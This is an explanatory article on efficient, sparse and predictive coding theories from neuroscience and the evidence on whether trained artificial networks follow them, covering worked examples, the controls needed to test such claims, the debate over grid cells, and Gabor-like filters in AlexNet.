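# Sparse coding and predictive coding as hypotheses about what artificial neural networks learn

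## What do efficient, sparse and predictive coding claim?

Efficient coding, sparse coding and predictive coding are related theories from neuroscience about how sensory systems represent the world. In efficient coding, sensory neurons carry as much information about natural inputs as their limited resources allow. In sparse coding, which is more specific, a few active neurons out of many represent each input. In predictive coding, the brain predicts its input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and passes on the difference.

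Researchers developed these theories to explain the eyes and brains of animals. But the theories are based on the statistics of natural images and sounds and on the limits of the system that processes them, and little of the mathematics depends on living cells. Artificial neural networks also learn from images, sounds and text, so researchers have asked whether the same theories predict what these networks learn.

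### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. One very common function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. With this function, inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −1 give a total of −1.5 and an activation of 0.

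Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often treat it as a direction in the space of possible activity patterns.

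The weights usually start out random. To train the network, the developer chooses a training loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The loss might measure how little probability the network gave to the right label for a picture, or to the right next word in a text. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over many examples.

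In most networks, the loss evaluates only the final output. It has no term that penalizes active units or compares neighbouring layers. So if a trained network has a sparse code, its designers usually did not explicitly train it to have one.

### Efficient coding

The psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out in 1954 that natural images are highly redundant, because what the eye receives at one place and moment correlates with what it receives nearby and shortly after. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* gives the example of two pixels a fixed distance apart, whose brightness values tend to be correlated. Because of such regularities, natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. A visual system that prepared equally for every possible image would waste most of its resources on images it will never receive.

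Horace Barlow, a physiologist, turned the observation into a hypothesis about neurons, best known from a paper of 1961: sensory pathways recode their input so as to reduce its redundancy. Information theory supplies the definitions, which Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, applied to the senses. A message with probability $P$ carries $-\log_2 P$ bits of information, so rare messages carry more than common ones. The average over all messages is the entropy $H$. The capacity $C$ is the most that the same symbols could carry if the source used them all equally often and independently of each other. Redundancy is the unused share:

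$$R = 1 - \frac{H}{C}$$

Atick's worked example is the DNA of an imaginary creature. Half of its bases are A, a quarter are T, and C and G make up an eighth each, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per base. A code that spends two binary digits on every base has a capacity of 2 bits, so its redundancy is 12.5 per cent. A better code gives more common bases shorter labels, writing A as 0, T as 10, C as 110 and G as 111. This reduces the average length to 1.75 digits and saves about 31 megabytes on a sequence of a billion bases. The redundancy in this example comes only from unequal frequencies, but redundancy can also come from correlations, as in English, where an H is likely to follow a T and a Q is very unlikely to. In natural images, correlations between neighbouring points account for much of the redundancy.

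Atick noted that real systems are noisy and that redundancy helps to tell signal from noise, so an efficient code should keep some redundancy when there is noise. The literature also defines "efficient" in different ways. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* defines it by the rate of reliable information, which it explicitly separates from saving energy, whereas *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* defines efficient coding as representing as much of the environment as possible while minimising the use of neural resources.

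An early and very clean test came from the fly. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied a class of cells at an early stage of the fly's compound eye that respond to contrast, meaning how much brighter or darker a point is than the background. Such a cell has a lowest and a highest response, and noise blurs responses that lie close together, so it has only a limited number of distinguishable levels. It carries the most information if it uses every level equally often. (This assumes that the noise is about the same at every level.) The best response to a contrast $s$ is then proportional to the share of natural contrasts that lie below $s$:

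$$f(s) = f_{max}\int_{-\infty}^{s} p(s')\,ds'$$

where $p$ is the distribution of contrasts in the fly's surroundings. Suppose that half of all contrasts fell in a narrow band around zero. The cell should then devote half of its response range to that band, so that its curve is steep where contrasts are common and nearly flat where they are rare. Laughlin found that the cells' measured response curve does approximate the cumulative distribution of contrasts in natural scenes. The shape of the predicted curve comes from the scenes alone, with nothing adjusted to fit the recordings, which makes the match hard to dismiss. It does concern one kind of cell and one simple quantity.

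Which code is efficient in this sense depends on the distribution of inputs. If the fly moved to a world with different contrasts, the same response curve would no longer be the best one. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) treats this dependence as the key insight in Barlow's idea.

### Sparse coding

Efficient coding leaves open what a good code for whole images looks like. The vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave an answer in 1996 and developed it in 1997. Take a small patch of a photograph and write its pixel values as a list $x$. Their model describes $x$ as a weighted sum of basic patterns $\phi_i$, each of which is itself a small image. The set of patterns is the dictionary, and the coefficient $a_i$ on a pattern stands for the activity of one neuron. In its most familiar form, the model looks for the patterns and activities that make this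 cost small:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real patch. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field also used other penalties, among them $\log(1+a_i^2)$. For the same sum of squares, all of these penalties are smaller when activity is concentrated in fewer neurons. With the penalty above, one neuron at an activity of 2 adds $2\lambda$, while four neurons, each at an activity of 1, add $4\lambda$.

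Minimising $E$ involves two processes. Inference keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the activities $a_i$ that minimise $E$ for each patch. Learning changes the patterns $\phi_i$ slowly, over many patches, to reduce the error that remains after inference. The model also has to limit the size of the patterns. Otherwise it could double every pattern and halve every activity, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

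A simple example shows where the sparsity comes from. Let the input $x$ be a single number, let the dictionary hold one pattern, $\phi = 1$, and let $\lambda = 0.5$. The quantity to minimize is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-a)^2 + 0.5|a|$. For positive $a$ its slope is $a - x + 0.5$, which is zero at $a = x - 0.5$, so an input of 2 gives $a = 1.5$. For an input of 0.3 the formula would give −0.2, which contradicts the assumption that $a$ is positive, and the minimum is at exactly $a = 0$. The neuron's activity is therefore slightly smaller than a strong input and exactly zero for a weak one. A squared penalty, $0.5a^2$, would instead halve every input, so 2 would become 1, 0.3 would become 0.15, and no nonzero input would give zero.

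With several patterns, neurons also compete. Take patches of two pixels and three patterns: one for the left pixel, $(1, 0)$, one for the right pixel, $(0, 1)$, and one for both together, $(0.71, 0.71)$. This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more patterns than the input has dimensions. The 1997 paper studied such dictionaries. Let the input be $(1, 1)$ and $\lambda$ be 0.1. Three ordinary filters, each taking the dot product of the input with its own pattern, would respond with 1, 1 and 1.41. Sparse inference leaves only the third neuron active, at about 1.31, because this gives the lowest value of the objective, about 0.14. The best reconstruction from the two single-pixel patterns gives 0.19. A neuron's activity thus depends on which other neurons can explain the same input, and one pass through independent filters cannot in general compute this dependence.

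Sparse coding became famous for a result about V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area on the main route from the eye. Each simple cell in V1 responds to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. The part or pattern of the input to which a cell responds is called its receptive field. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, describe how Olshausen and Field's model learned small, localised, oriented patterns from patches of natural images, similar to the receptive fields of simple cells, although edges were not built into the model. The patterns were more global when a squared penalty replaced the sparse one. The model assumes that the world contains a wide variety of features but any one object contains only a few of them, an assumption Jiang and Rao call a prior. Edge-like filters also appear in the first layers of trained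 image networks, though perhaps for a different reason.

Sparse coding grew out of efficient coding, but it reduces the number of neurons active at once rather than the total number of neurons. The code can be overcomplete, meaning that it has more neurons than the input has values.

### Predictive coding

The phrase "predictive coding" first described a way to remove redundancy in the eye. In 1982 Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed that the retina predicts the light at each point from a weighted sum of the light at nearby points and at earlier moments, and sends on only the difference between the actual and predicted light. They presented this scheme as satisfying Barlow's redundancy reduction hypothesis. The eye has far fewer output neurons than receptors, so it must compress the receptors' signals. Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii attribute the subtraction to inhibitory connections that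 run forward through the retina, with no feedback from the brain.

Suppose six light readings in a row are 10, 10, 10, 14, 14 and 14, and each of the four inner readings is predicted as the average of its two neighbours. Subtracting the predictions from the readings leaves 0, −2, 2, 0, with nonzero values only at the edge between the two uniform stretches. In dim light, noise makes single readings unreliable, so the prediction has to average over a wider neighbourhood to cancel it. According to Jiang and Rao, Srinivasan and his co-authors observed this widening in the fly's eye.

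In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the phrase a much more ambitious meaning. They proposed that the visual cortex as a whole is a hierarchy of predictors. Connections from higher areas down to lower ones carry predictions of the lower areas' activity, and connections upward carry the errors. Each level holds an estimate $\mathbf{r}$ of the causes of its input, for instance which edges are present. A matrix of weights $U$ turns this estimate into a prediction $U\mathbf{r}$ of the input $\mathbf{x}$, and the level above sends down its own prediction $\mathbf{r}^{td}$ of what $\mathbf{r}$ should be. In the linear case, and leaving aside the penalties on the weights and on the higher level, the cost is

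$$H = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{x}-U\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}\|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}^{td}\|^2 + g(\mathbf{r})$$

The first term is the error about the input and the second is the disagreement with the level above. Dividing by the variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{td}^2$ gives less weight to whichever source is noisier. The function $g$ expresses a prior, an expectation about which estimates are plausible before any input arrives. Gradient descent on $H$ yields a rule for changing the estimate, with step size $k$:

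$$\mathbf{r} \leftarrow \mathbf{r} + \frac{k}{\sigma^2}U^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-U\mathbf{r}) + \frac{k}{\sigma_{td}^2}(\mathbf{r}^{td}-\mathbf{r}) - \frac{k}{2}g'(\mathbf{r})$$

Gradient descent changes the weights during training, as in ordinary networks, but here it also changes the activity anew for each input. The rule also implies that some neurons must hold $\mathbf{r}$, others must compute the differences, and connections must run in both directions.

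In a simple example, one unit has weight 1, variance 1, no prior and no level above it. The input is 2 and the step size is 0.5, so each step adds half the error to the estimate. The estimate goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, while the error goes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and approaches 0. If a higher level predicts 1 and is as reliable as the input, the estimate settles at 1.5, halfway between the prediction and the input. If the higher level's variance is ten times larger, the estimate settles at about 1.91, closer to the input.

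Jiang and Rao point out that in the first of these steps, all predictions are still zero, so the error equals the input. The update therefore just multiplies the input by a set of weights, as a standard feedforward layer does. Predictive coding differs from such a layer in the later steps, when predictions flow down and the estimates change in response. The weights change more slowly than the estimates. Once the estimates have settled, each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error times the activity of the unit that made the prediction. Both quantities are present at the connection itself. Jiang and Rao contrast this with backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in artificial networks, which has to carry error information back through all the layers.

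Rao and Ballard used the model to explain endstopping, a long-standing puzzle about V1. Some neurons respond strongly to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends beyond their receptive field, even though the part inside the field has not changed. In natural images, a short piece of line is usually part of a longer one. A network that has learned this predicts the middle of a long bar well and an isolated short bar badly, so its error-detecting units respond to the short bar but not the long one. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from the higher level, these units kept responding to long bars.

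In predictive coding, predictable input should silence only the error units. The units that hold the estimate have to stay active to produce the prediction. Jiang and Rao devote a section of their review to the common misconception that predictable input silences the whole brain. In the basic model, "prediction" means a guess about the input that is present now, and Rao and Ballard's simulations used still images, though other versions predict over time. Training a language model to predict the next word is different from having the network compare predictions with its own internal activity.

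### How the theories fit together

Sparse coding and Rao and Ballard's predictive coding share most of their mathematics. The predictive coding cost becomes twice Olshausen and Field's cost if we remove the level above, set $\sigma^2$ to 1 and choose $g(\mathbf{r}) = 2\lambda\sum|r_j|$. Jiang and Rao write that sparse coding is in this sense a special case of predictive coding, with a prior under which most causes are probably absent. The one-unit example shows the same thing. With the sparse penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$, its estimate settles at 1.5, the same answer as before, instead of approaching 2, and an error of 0.5 remains.

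These principles can also be combined in other ways. In *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, Lian and Burkitt (2025) built a two-layer model that implements sparse coding within a predictive coding structure, and related both to divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the activity of its neighbours. They describe the connections between these principles as still poorly understood.

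The theories share a formula but disagree about what neurons should do. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, treated them as special cases of one optimisation problem and then varied its settings. These included the noise in the signal, the task the code serves and the complexity of the signal, according to a summary from their institute, IST Austria's *Unifying the theories of neural information encoding* (2017). The best code depends on the task. If neurons have to preserve information about past input and noise is low, the best code always decorrelates, meaning it removes what successive inputs have in common. If they have to preserve information about the future, the best code may decorrelate its inputs or make them more correlated, depending on the statistics of the stimulus.

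A light that drifts slowly in brightness and also flickers at random gives a rough intuition for this. A neuron that encodes the light's past needs to keep the flicker, but one that predicts its future does better to average the flicker away, since it carries no information about what comes next. Averaging makes the neuron's successive responses more alike. Chalk and colleagues found that for naturalistic movies, too, the two goals lead to qualitatively different tuning to motion and different levels of sparsity. Whether the units of an efficient code should be sparse or decorrelated therefore depends on the code's goal and constraints.

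The term "predictive coding" refers to two different ideas. For Chalk and colleagues, a predictive code keeps the information that helps to predict the future. In the retinal scheme of 1982, and in the upward connections of Rao and Ballard's model, the signal is what remains of the input after the predictable part is subtracted. In *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, Price and Gavornik (2022) complain that the literature on efficient coding in the cortex uses the same terms for different things, and predictive coding is a clear example.

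The unified theory's adjustable goals let it make predictions for the in-between cases, but they also give defenders of efficient coding more ways to accommodate an awkward result after the fact. Tkačik told IST Austria that experimenters find it extremely hard to tell whether a neuron contradicts their favourite theory or the theory is merely incomplete. *Bayesian efficient coding* goes further and lets the theorist choose freely which loss the code should minimise. The more freedom a theory allows, the more a test of it depends on fixing the goal and the constraints before looking at the data.

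### The evidence from brains

The case for efficient coding is strongest near the sensory surface. Besides Laughlin's fly neurons, the evidence includes the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Dan and colleagues found in 1996 that its output is decorrelated over time when the animal sees natural stimuli, but not when it sees white noise. Jiang and Rao read this as a sign that the relay is tuned to natural statistics in particular, and it is hard to see why a general-purpose filter would behave that way. The simple version of the hypothesis fits the cortex less well, because V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres and so is not compressing the image into fewer channels.

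Several experiments have found that V1 neurons respond more sparsely than expected when a stimulus also covers the area around their receptive field. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* calls this encouraging for sparse coding but adds that sparse responses do not imply that a model that optimises sparsity can explain V1's responses. A neuron might respond rarely for other reasons.

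Predictive coding has attracted the most experiments and probably the most argument. In a 2012 study by Keller and colleagues, which Jiang and Rao review, mice ran on a treadmill while the visual scene moved in step with them, occasionally freezing for a second. Of the recorded neurons in the visual cortex, 13.0 per cent responded mainly to these mismatches, and they responded more strongly the faster the mouse was running, as an error signal should. Another 23.6 per cent responded mainly when the scene moved as expected. The theory needs such neurons, but Rao and Ballard placed them in the deep layers of the cortex, and these recordings came from the upper layers, where the error neurons should be. Jiang and Rao regard the experimental evidence as mounting, though their review is favourable to the theory and Rao is one of its founders.

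Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, recorded from three successive areas in monkeys that respond to faces. They showed pictures of faces with the parts in their normal positions or rearranged, such as with a single eye in the middle, and chose the pictures so that both kinds drove the lowest area about equally at first. Between 60 and 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, 66 per cent of the 115 sites in that area responded more strongly to the normal arrangement. Between 100 and 130 milliseconds, only 34 per cent did, while the highest area continued to respond more strongly to normal faces. Models that compute errors between stages reproduced this reversal, but models with adaptation, lateral inhibition or normalization did not.

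This is better evidence than a response to surprise alone, because the experimenters tested rival explanations against each other and most of them failed. But it shows only that a model fits the timing of responses in two monkeys, and it does not identify the neurons that make the comparison. Price and Gavornik consider it universally accepted that the brain makes predictions, but see little agreement about how or under which conditions.

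Endstopping, which Rao and Ballard used to argue for predictive coding, has also become harder to attribute to one theory. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* reports that a simulated sparse coding model produced a wide variety of effects from outside the receptive field, a family that includes endstopping. If both theories predict much the same behaviour, finding it in a neuron does little to decide between them.

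## What would show that a trained network follows one of these theories?

Saying that a trained network "follows" one of these theories can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. A property claim is that the network's code has a characteristic the theory describes, such as sparsity. A cause claim is that the pressure the theory describes, such as a penalty on activity, produced that characteristic. A mechanism claim is that parts of the network carry out the computation the theory describes.

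For sparsity, a property claim might be that an average photograph activates fewer than 5 per cent of the units in some layer. Counting active units tests this, and an average of 40 per cent would refute it. The cause claim might be that the layer became sparse because training penalised activity. That claim is wrong if the same network becomes equally sparse when trained without the penalty. The mechanism claim would be that the layer performs sparse inference, in which units compete to explain the input. In the earlier example with two pixels and three patterns, the unit for both pixels kept the two single-pixel units inactive. If an experimenter switches that unit off, sparse inference should raise the activity of the other two to about 0.9 each. If they stay inactive, the layer is not performing sparse inference, even if few of its units are active.

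For a network that processes video, the property claim of predictive coding might be that certain units respond less to a frame that continues the previous motion than to one that breaks it. Equal responses, or larger ones to the expected frame, would count against this claim. The cause claim might be that training to predict the next frame produced this difference in response. That claim would lose its support if a network trained to label the videos showed the same difference. The mechanism claim is that these units subtract a prediction, held by other units, from the input and pass on the remainder. An experimenter can test this by changing the activity that supposedly holds the prediction while keeping the input the same. If the supposed error units do not react, they are not subtracting that prediction from the input, and may instead respond less to anything they have just received.

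Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for the word "representation" in *Use and usability*. An internal state can carry information in a format that later stages could easily use and still have no effect on what the system does. So decoding prediction errors from a layer supports a property claim, but does not show that the network uses those errors.

### What each control rules out

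The simplest control is an untrained network of the same design. If a layer sets negative totals to zero and its random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, about half of its units will output zero on any input before training. If half still output zero after training, the architecture is enough to explain that sparsity. Random baselines also matter for sparse autoencoders, the small networks researchers use to rewrite another network's activity as a sparse combination of directions.

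Training can also make a network sparse by changing the distribution of its weight values, without arranging the weights into useful patterns. It might make most of them negative, which would silence many units whatever the input. To check for this, researchers shuffle the trained weights within each layer. If the shuffled network is as sparse as the original, the distribution of weight values is enough to explain the sparsity.

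To test whether image statistics shape a network's code, researchers have trained networks on rotated images and on images with shifted hues. Under efficient coding, the best code depends on the distribution of inputs, so a network trained on different images should learn a different code. If the code stays the same, the altered statistics did not shape it.

Comparing networks trained on different objectives helps test whether a result is specific to one of them. If a network trained to label photographs and one trained to predict video both develop edge-like filters, the filters are not specific to either objective.

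To test directly whether a training pressure causes a property, researchers remove the pressure and retrain the network with everything else unchanged. If the property disappears, the pressure was necessary for it in that network, though other things may have been necessary too. To test a claim about the trained network's mechanism, researchers silence some units or set their activity to chosen values, then check whether later activity and the output change as the theory predicts.

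### How much a result should change our minds

These controls matter because a successful prediction is weak evidence when the rival explanation makes the same prediction. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For a theory $T$, a rival $R$ and a result $E$,

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the theory $T$ and its rival $R$ are the only candidates and start out equally likely. If the result has a probability of 0.95 under the theory and 0.90 under the rival, observing it raises belief in the theory from 50 to only 51 per cent. Ten independent results of this kind would raise it to 63 per cent. If the result instead has a probability of 0.20 under the rival, a single observation raises belief in the theory from 50 to 83 per cent.

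The more informative test also lowers belief in the theory further if the result fails to appear, to 6 per cent in the second case compared with 33 per cent in the first.

### A cautionary case: grid cells

In rats and other mammals, a grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire at one or a few places. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Most researchers think grid cells are used for path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements.

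In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in recurrent networks they had trained to track position. Units in a recurrent network feed their activity back to each other at the next time step. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) gave 100 units the speed and direction of a simulated animal and trained them to output its two coordinates. The loss penalised large input and output weights, and it also penalised the units' squared activity as a stand-in for metabolic cost. Some units became active at positions that formed a lattice, but the lattices were rectangular in square arenas, where real grid cells usually keep a hexagonal pattern. The lattices did not appear when Cueva and Wei removed either the metabolic cost or the noise they had added to the units, which supports the claim that both helped cause the lattices in this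 network. They related the finding to Barlow and to Olshausen and Field, but conceded that a grid is far from the sparsest possible code for position.

The other group, Andrea Banino and colleagues, trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. They concluded that grid-like representations emerge in a generic network trained to path-integrate.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, doubted that training on path integration explained why earlier networks had developed grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions and training targets. Their search favoured finding grid-like units, because they concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before and counted a network as a possible success if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-likeness.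 Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed grid-like units.

What mattered was the target. Networks that had to output coordinates, or the activity of place cells with a simple bump around one location, did not form grids. Grids needed target cells with an inhibitory surround, and almost always one specific version of it. Real place cells do not show such a surround. They also vary in size, and many fire at several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well and the grids disappeared. (The settings they list include a penalty on weights but not the cost on activity that Cueva and Wei found necessary, so this was not a direct repeat of the earlier experiment.)

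A little mathematics shows how a target can put a lattice into a network. A target with an inhibitory surround is a narrow bump minus a wider one. In one dimension, at distance $d$ from the cell's preferred place, it is

$$f(d) = \alpha_E e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

where the $\sigma$s are the widths of the bumps and the $\alpha$s their heights. This curve is also a sum of waves. Up to a constant, the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is

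$$\tilde f(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

Without the second term, the strength is greatest at $k=0$, which corresponds to a uniform level. With widths of 1 and 2 and heights of 1 and 0.5, the terms cancel at $k=0$, and the strongest wave has $k \approx 0.96$, so it repeats about every 6.5 units of distance. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. A network with limited capacity reproduces such targets best by representing the strongest waves. In two dimensions, three waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to a hexagonal lattice. In the simulations, too, the spacing followed the width the researchers had chosen, and almost every network formed a single module.

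Much of this theory came from a group that defended the link with path integration, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, who had presented earlier versions before the critique. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they found that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. They got clean hexagons by using targets with an inhibitory surround and preventing negative activity. The same combination produced hexagons in a feedforward network that does no path integration.

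Sorscher and colleagues answered the critique in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that grids had appeared exactly where their theory predicts them and nowhere else. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied that this confirmed their own point, because the theory is about wave patterns in the targets, not path integration. They also disputed the theory's accuracy, reporting that even within the range where it predicts grids, networks formed them only occasionally, and runs that differed only in their random seed could give different results. Sorscher's group had released new code that produced square lattices from simple bumps, but these depended on heavy dropout, the random silencing of units during training. Without dropout, the lattices disappeared and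 the networks still tracked position well. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), a workshop paper, concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Both sides find that the choice of target largely determines whether grids appear. The strongest evidence against path integration as the sole cause is the defenders' own result with feedforward networks. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, had also reported grid-like behaviour in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They took this as support for grid coding as an effective representation in general, but it also makes a grid-like unit poor evidence for any particular task.

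Later work suggests that path integration does play some part in producing grid cells. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports hexagonal grids in several types of recurrent network when the velocity input is scaled so that a step of a given length changes the activity by the same amount in every direction. Dorrell and Whittington, who helped develop one of the theories they review, find in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) that efficient coding of position alone tends to favour place cells. A grid cell fires identically at every point of its lattice, and the other cells in its module do not distinguish those points either, which is a serious flaw in a code meant only to identify places. Models without path integration can produce hexagonal grids, but their lattices are rotated relative to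 each other, and adding path integration aligns them. In an aligned module, the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is.

There is less support for the claim that trained networks use the same mechanism as the brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe experiments in which standard recurrent networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells, because units with striped firing patterns seemed to perform the computation. In animals, selectively disrupting grid cells impaired path integration. So although the networks had units that looked like grid cells, they apparently path-integrated by a different method.

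A close statistical match to brain recordings would not have revealed this. Another group's path-integrating networks had predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspected that the networks scored well because their activity varied along many independent dimensions, which gives a regression more independent predictors to fit the recordings with. Across architectures, higher-dimensional networks did tend to score better, though the three researchers cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence.

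### When the principle is already in the loss

Researchers can build the result they are looking for into a network through its training targets or its loss function. Olshausen and Field's loss function includes a penalty on activity, so finding few active neurons after minimising it shows that the minimisation worked. It is no evidence that a network trained without the penalty would become sparse. Similarly, if a designer wires in units that subtract predictions from inputs, finding prediction errors in those units is no evidence that a network without that wiring would learn to compute them.

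Models with a built-in pressure can still provide evidence when they produce results that nobody built in. Olshausen and Field built in sparsity, and their model produced small, oriented edges. Cueva and Wei penalized activity, and their network produced lattices. These experiments show that a pressure can produce a certain code under certain conditions, but not whether it did so in a brain or in a network with a different loss. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete explain that, in general, many losses can share the same solution and a single loss can have several.

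Anyone who claims that a property emerged unaided has to check the whole training procedure, not just whether the loss contains an explicit penalty. The square lattices, for example, depended on dropout, which adds no term to the loss.

### Are the theories too flexible to test?

Some critics think the theories can accommodate almost any experimental outcome. *Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?* (Kogo and Trengove, 2015) makes this case against predictive coding. The theory places error neurons and neurons that represent the input in the same local circuit, so a rise in activity can mean that the input violated a prediction or that it matched one. Rao and Ballard treated endstopped cells as error units. Other experiments found neurons that respond more strongly to a line segment when further segments continue it outside the receptive field, but a defender can say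 that these neurons represent the input and that the prediction strengthened their response. Kogo and Trengove call this the "multiple choices" problem.

They also examined a well-known proposal for how cortical circuits could compute errors, which did not explain how the excitatory signal from the higher area becomes a subtraction. Negative errors are another difficulty, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. It could signal them by dropping below a baseline rate, but then a perfect prediction would leave it firing at that baseline instead of silencing it. Separate neurons for positive and negative errors would avoid this, but the theory would then have to specify them.

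Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) argue in *Testable or bust* that predictive processing, the wider programme that applies these ideas to cognition, can be adjusted to explain any phenomenon, including ones that do not exist. They would treat it as a modelling framework rather than a theory.

Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* that the theory can be tested. Its basic form predicts that an expected stimulus causes little error and therefore little response, so a larger response to the more expected stimulus would count against it. They acknowledge that precision, the weight the system gives to an error, could reconcile the theory with such a result. Precision corresponds to $1/\sigma^2$ in Rao and Ballard's cost function. Suppose that an expected stimulus causes an error of 0.5 and a surprising one an error of 1. If the precisions are 4 and 1, the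 weighted errors are 2 and 1, so the expected stimulus gets the larger response. A theorist who can choose the precisions after seeing the data can therefore fit either result.

I think the best response is to test specific versions of these theories, with the constraint and the input distribution fixed in advance, rather than defend the general frameworks. Laughlin tested the fly this way, and the cells' responses could have contradicted his prediction. Other versions have failed. Dorrell and Whittington describe a mathematical model of efficient coding by Sengupta and colleagues that treats nearby positions as similar, rules out negative activity and allows unlimited neurons. Under these assumptions, the optimal code consists of place cells, so this version is wrong about the entorhinal cortex.

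It is easier to specify a testable version of either theory for artificial networks, because researchers know the training data and the loss and can record every unit. They still have to choose the layer, the measure and the threshold before they see the results. Almost any measurement is compatible with the claim that vision networks are sparse. A testable version is that fewer than 5 per cent of the units in the third layer respond to an average test photograph, and that at least twice as many do after training without the activity penalty. This version is false if either condition fails.

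## Why do the first layers of image networks look like sparse codes?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network, now known as AlexNet, to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each unit in its first layer responds to a small pattern of pixels, called a filter, and many of the filters are striped patches at various angles. They resemble both the patterns that sparse coding finds in natural images and the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, yet AlexNet's loss had no term for sparsity. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) cites AlexNet as an example of localised filters that emerge without any explicit pressure towards sparse activity.

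Some of the resemblance comes from the design. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its first-layer filters cover only 11 by 11 pixels, so they cannot span a whole photograph. Sparse coding models also receive one small patch at a time. An explanation therefore has to account for the pattern within each filter, in particular why it has stripes and why they fade out.

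### Gabor filters and principal components

Researchers describe such filters as Gabor-like, after a function that multiplies a wave by a bell curve:

$$G(u,v) = e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2s^2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\ell}+\theta\right)$$

Here $u$ is the position across the stripes and $v$ the position along them, $s$ sets the size of the patch, $\ell$ is the width of one light-dark cycle, and $\theta$ shifts the stripes sideways. With $s = 2$, $\ell = 8$ and $\theta$ chosen to make the middle weight zero, one row of seven weights is −0.23, −0.61, −0.62, 0, 0.62, 0.61, 0.23. If all seven pixels have the same brightness, the weights cancel and the response is 0. If the first four pixels have a brightness of 10 and the last three of 14, the response is about 5.8. The filter detects an edge at one place and one angle.

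Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data, does not find such filters. It finds the pattern along which the data vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. It uses only covariances, which measure how strongly two pixels vary together. In natural images, the covariance of two pixels depends on the distance between them and hardly at all on where they are in the image.

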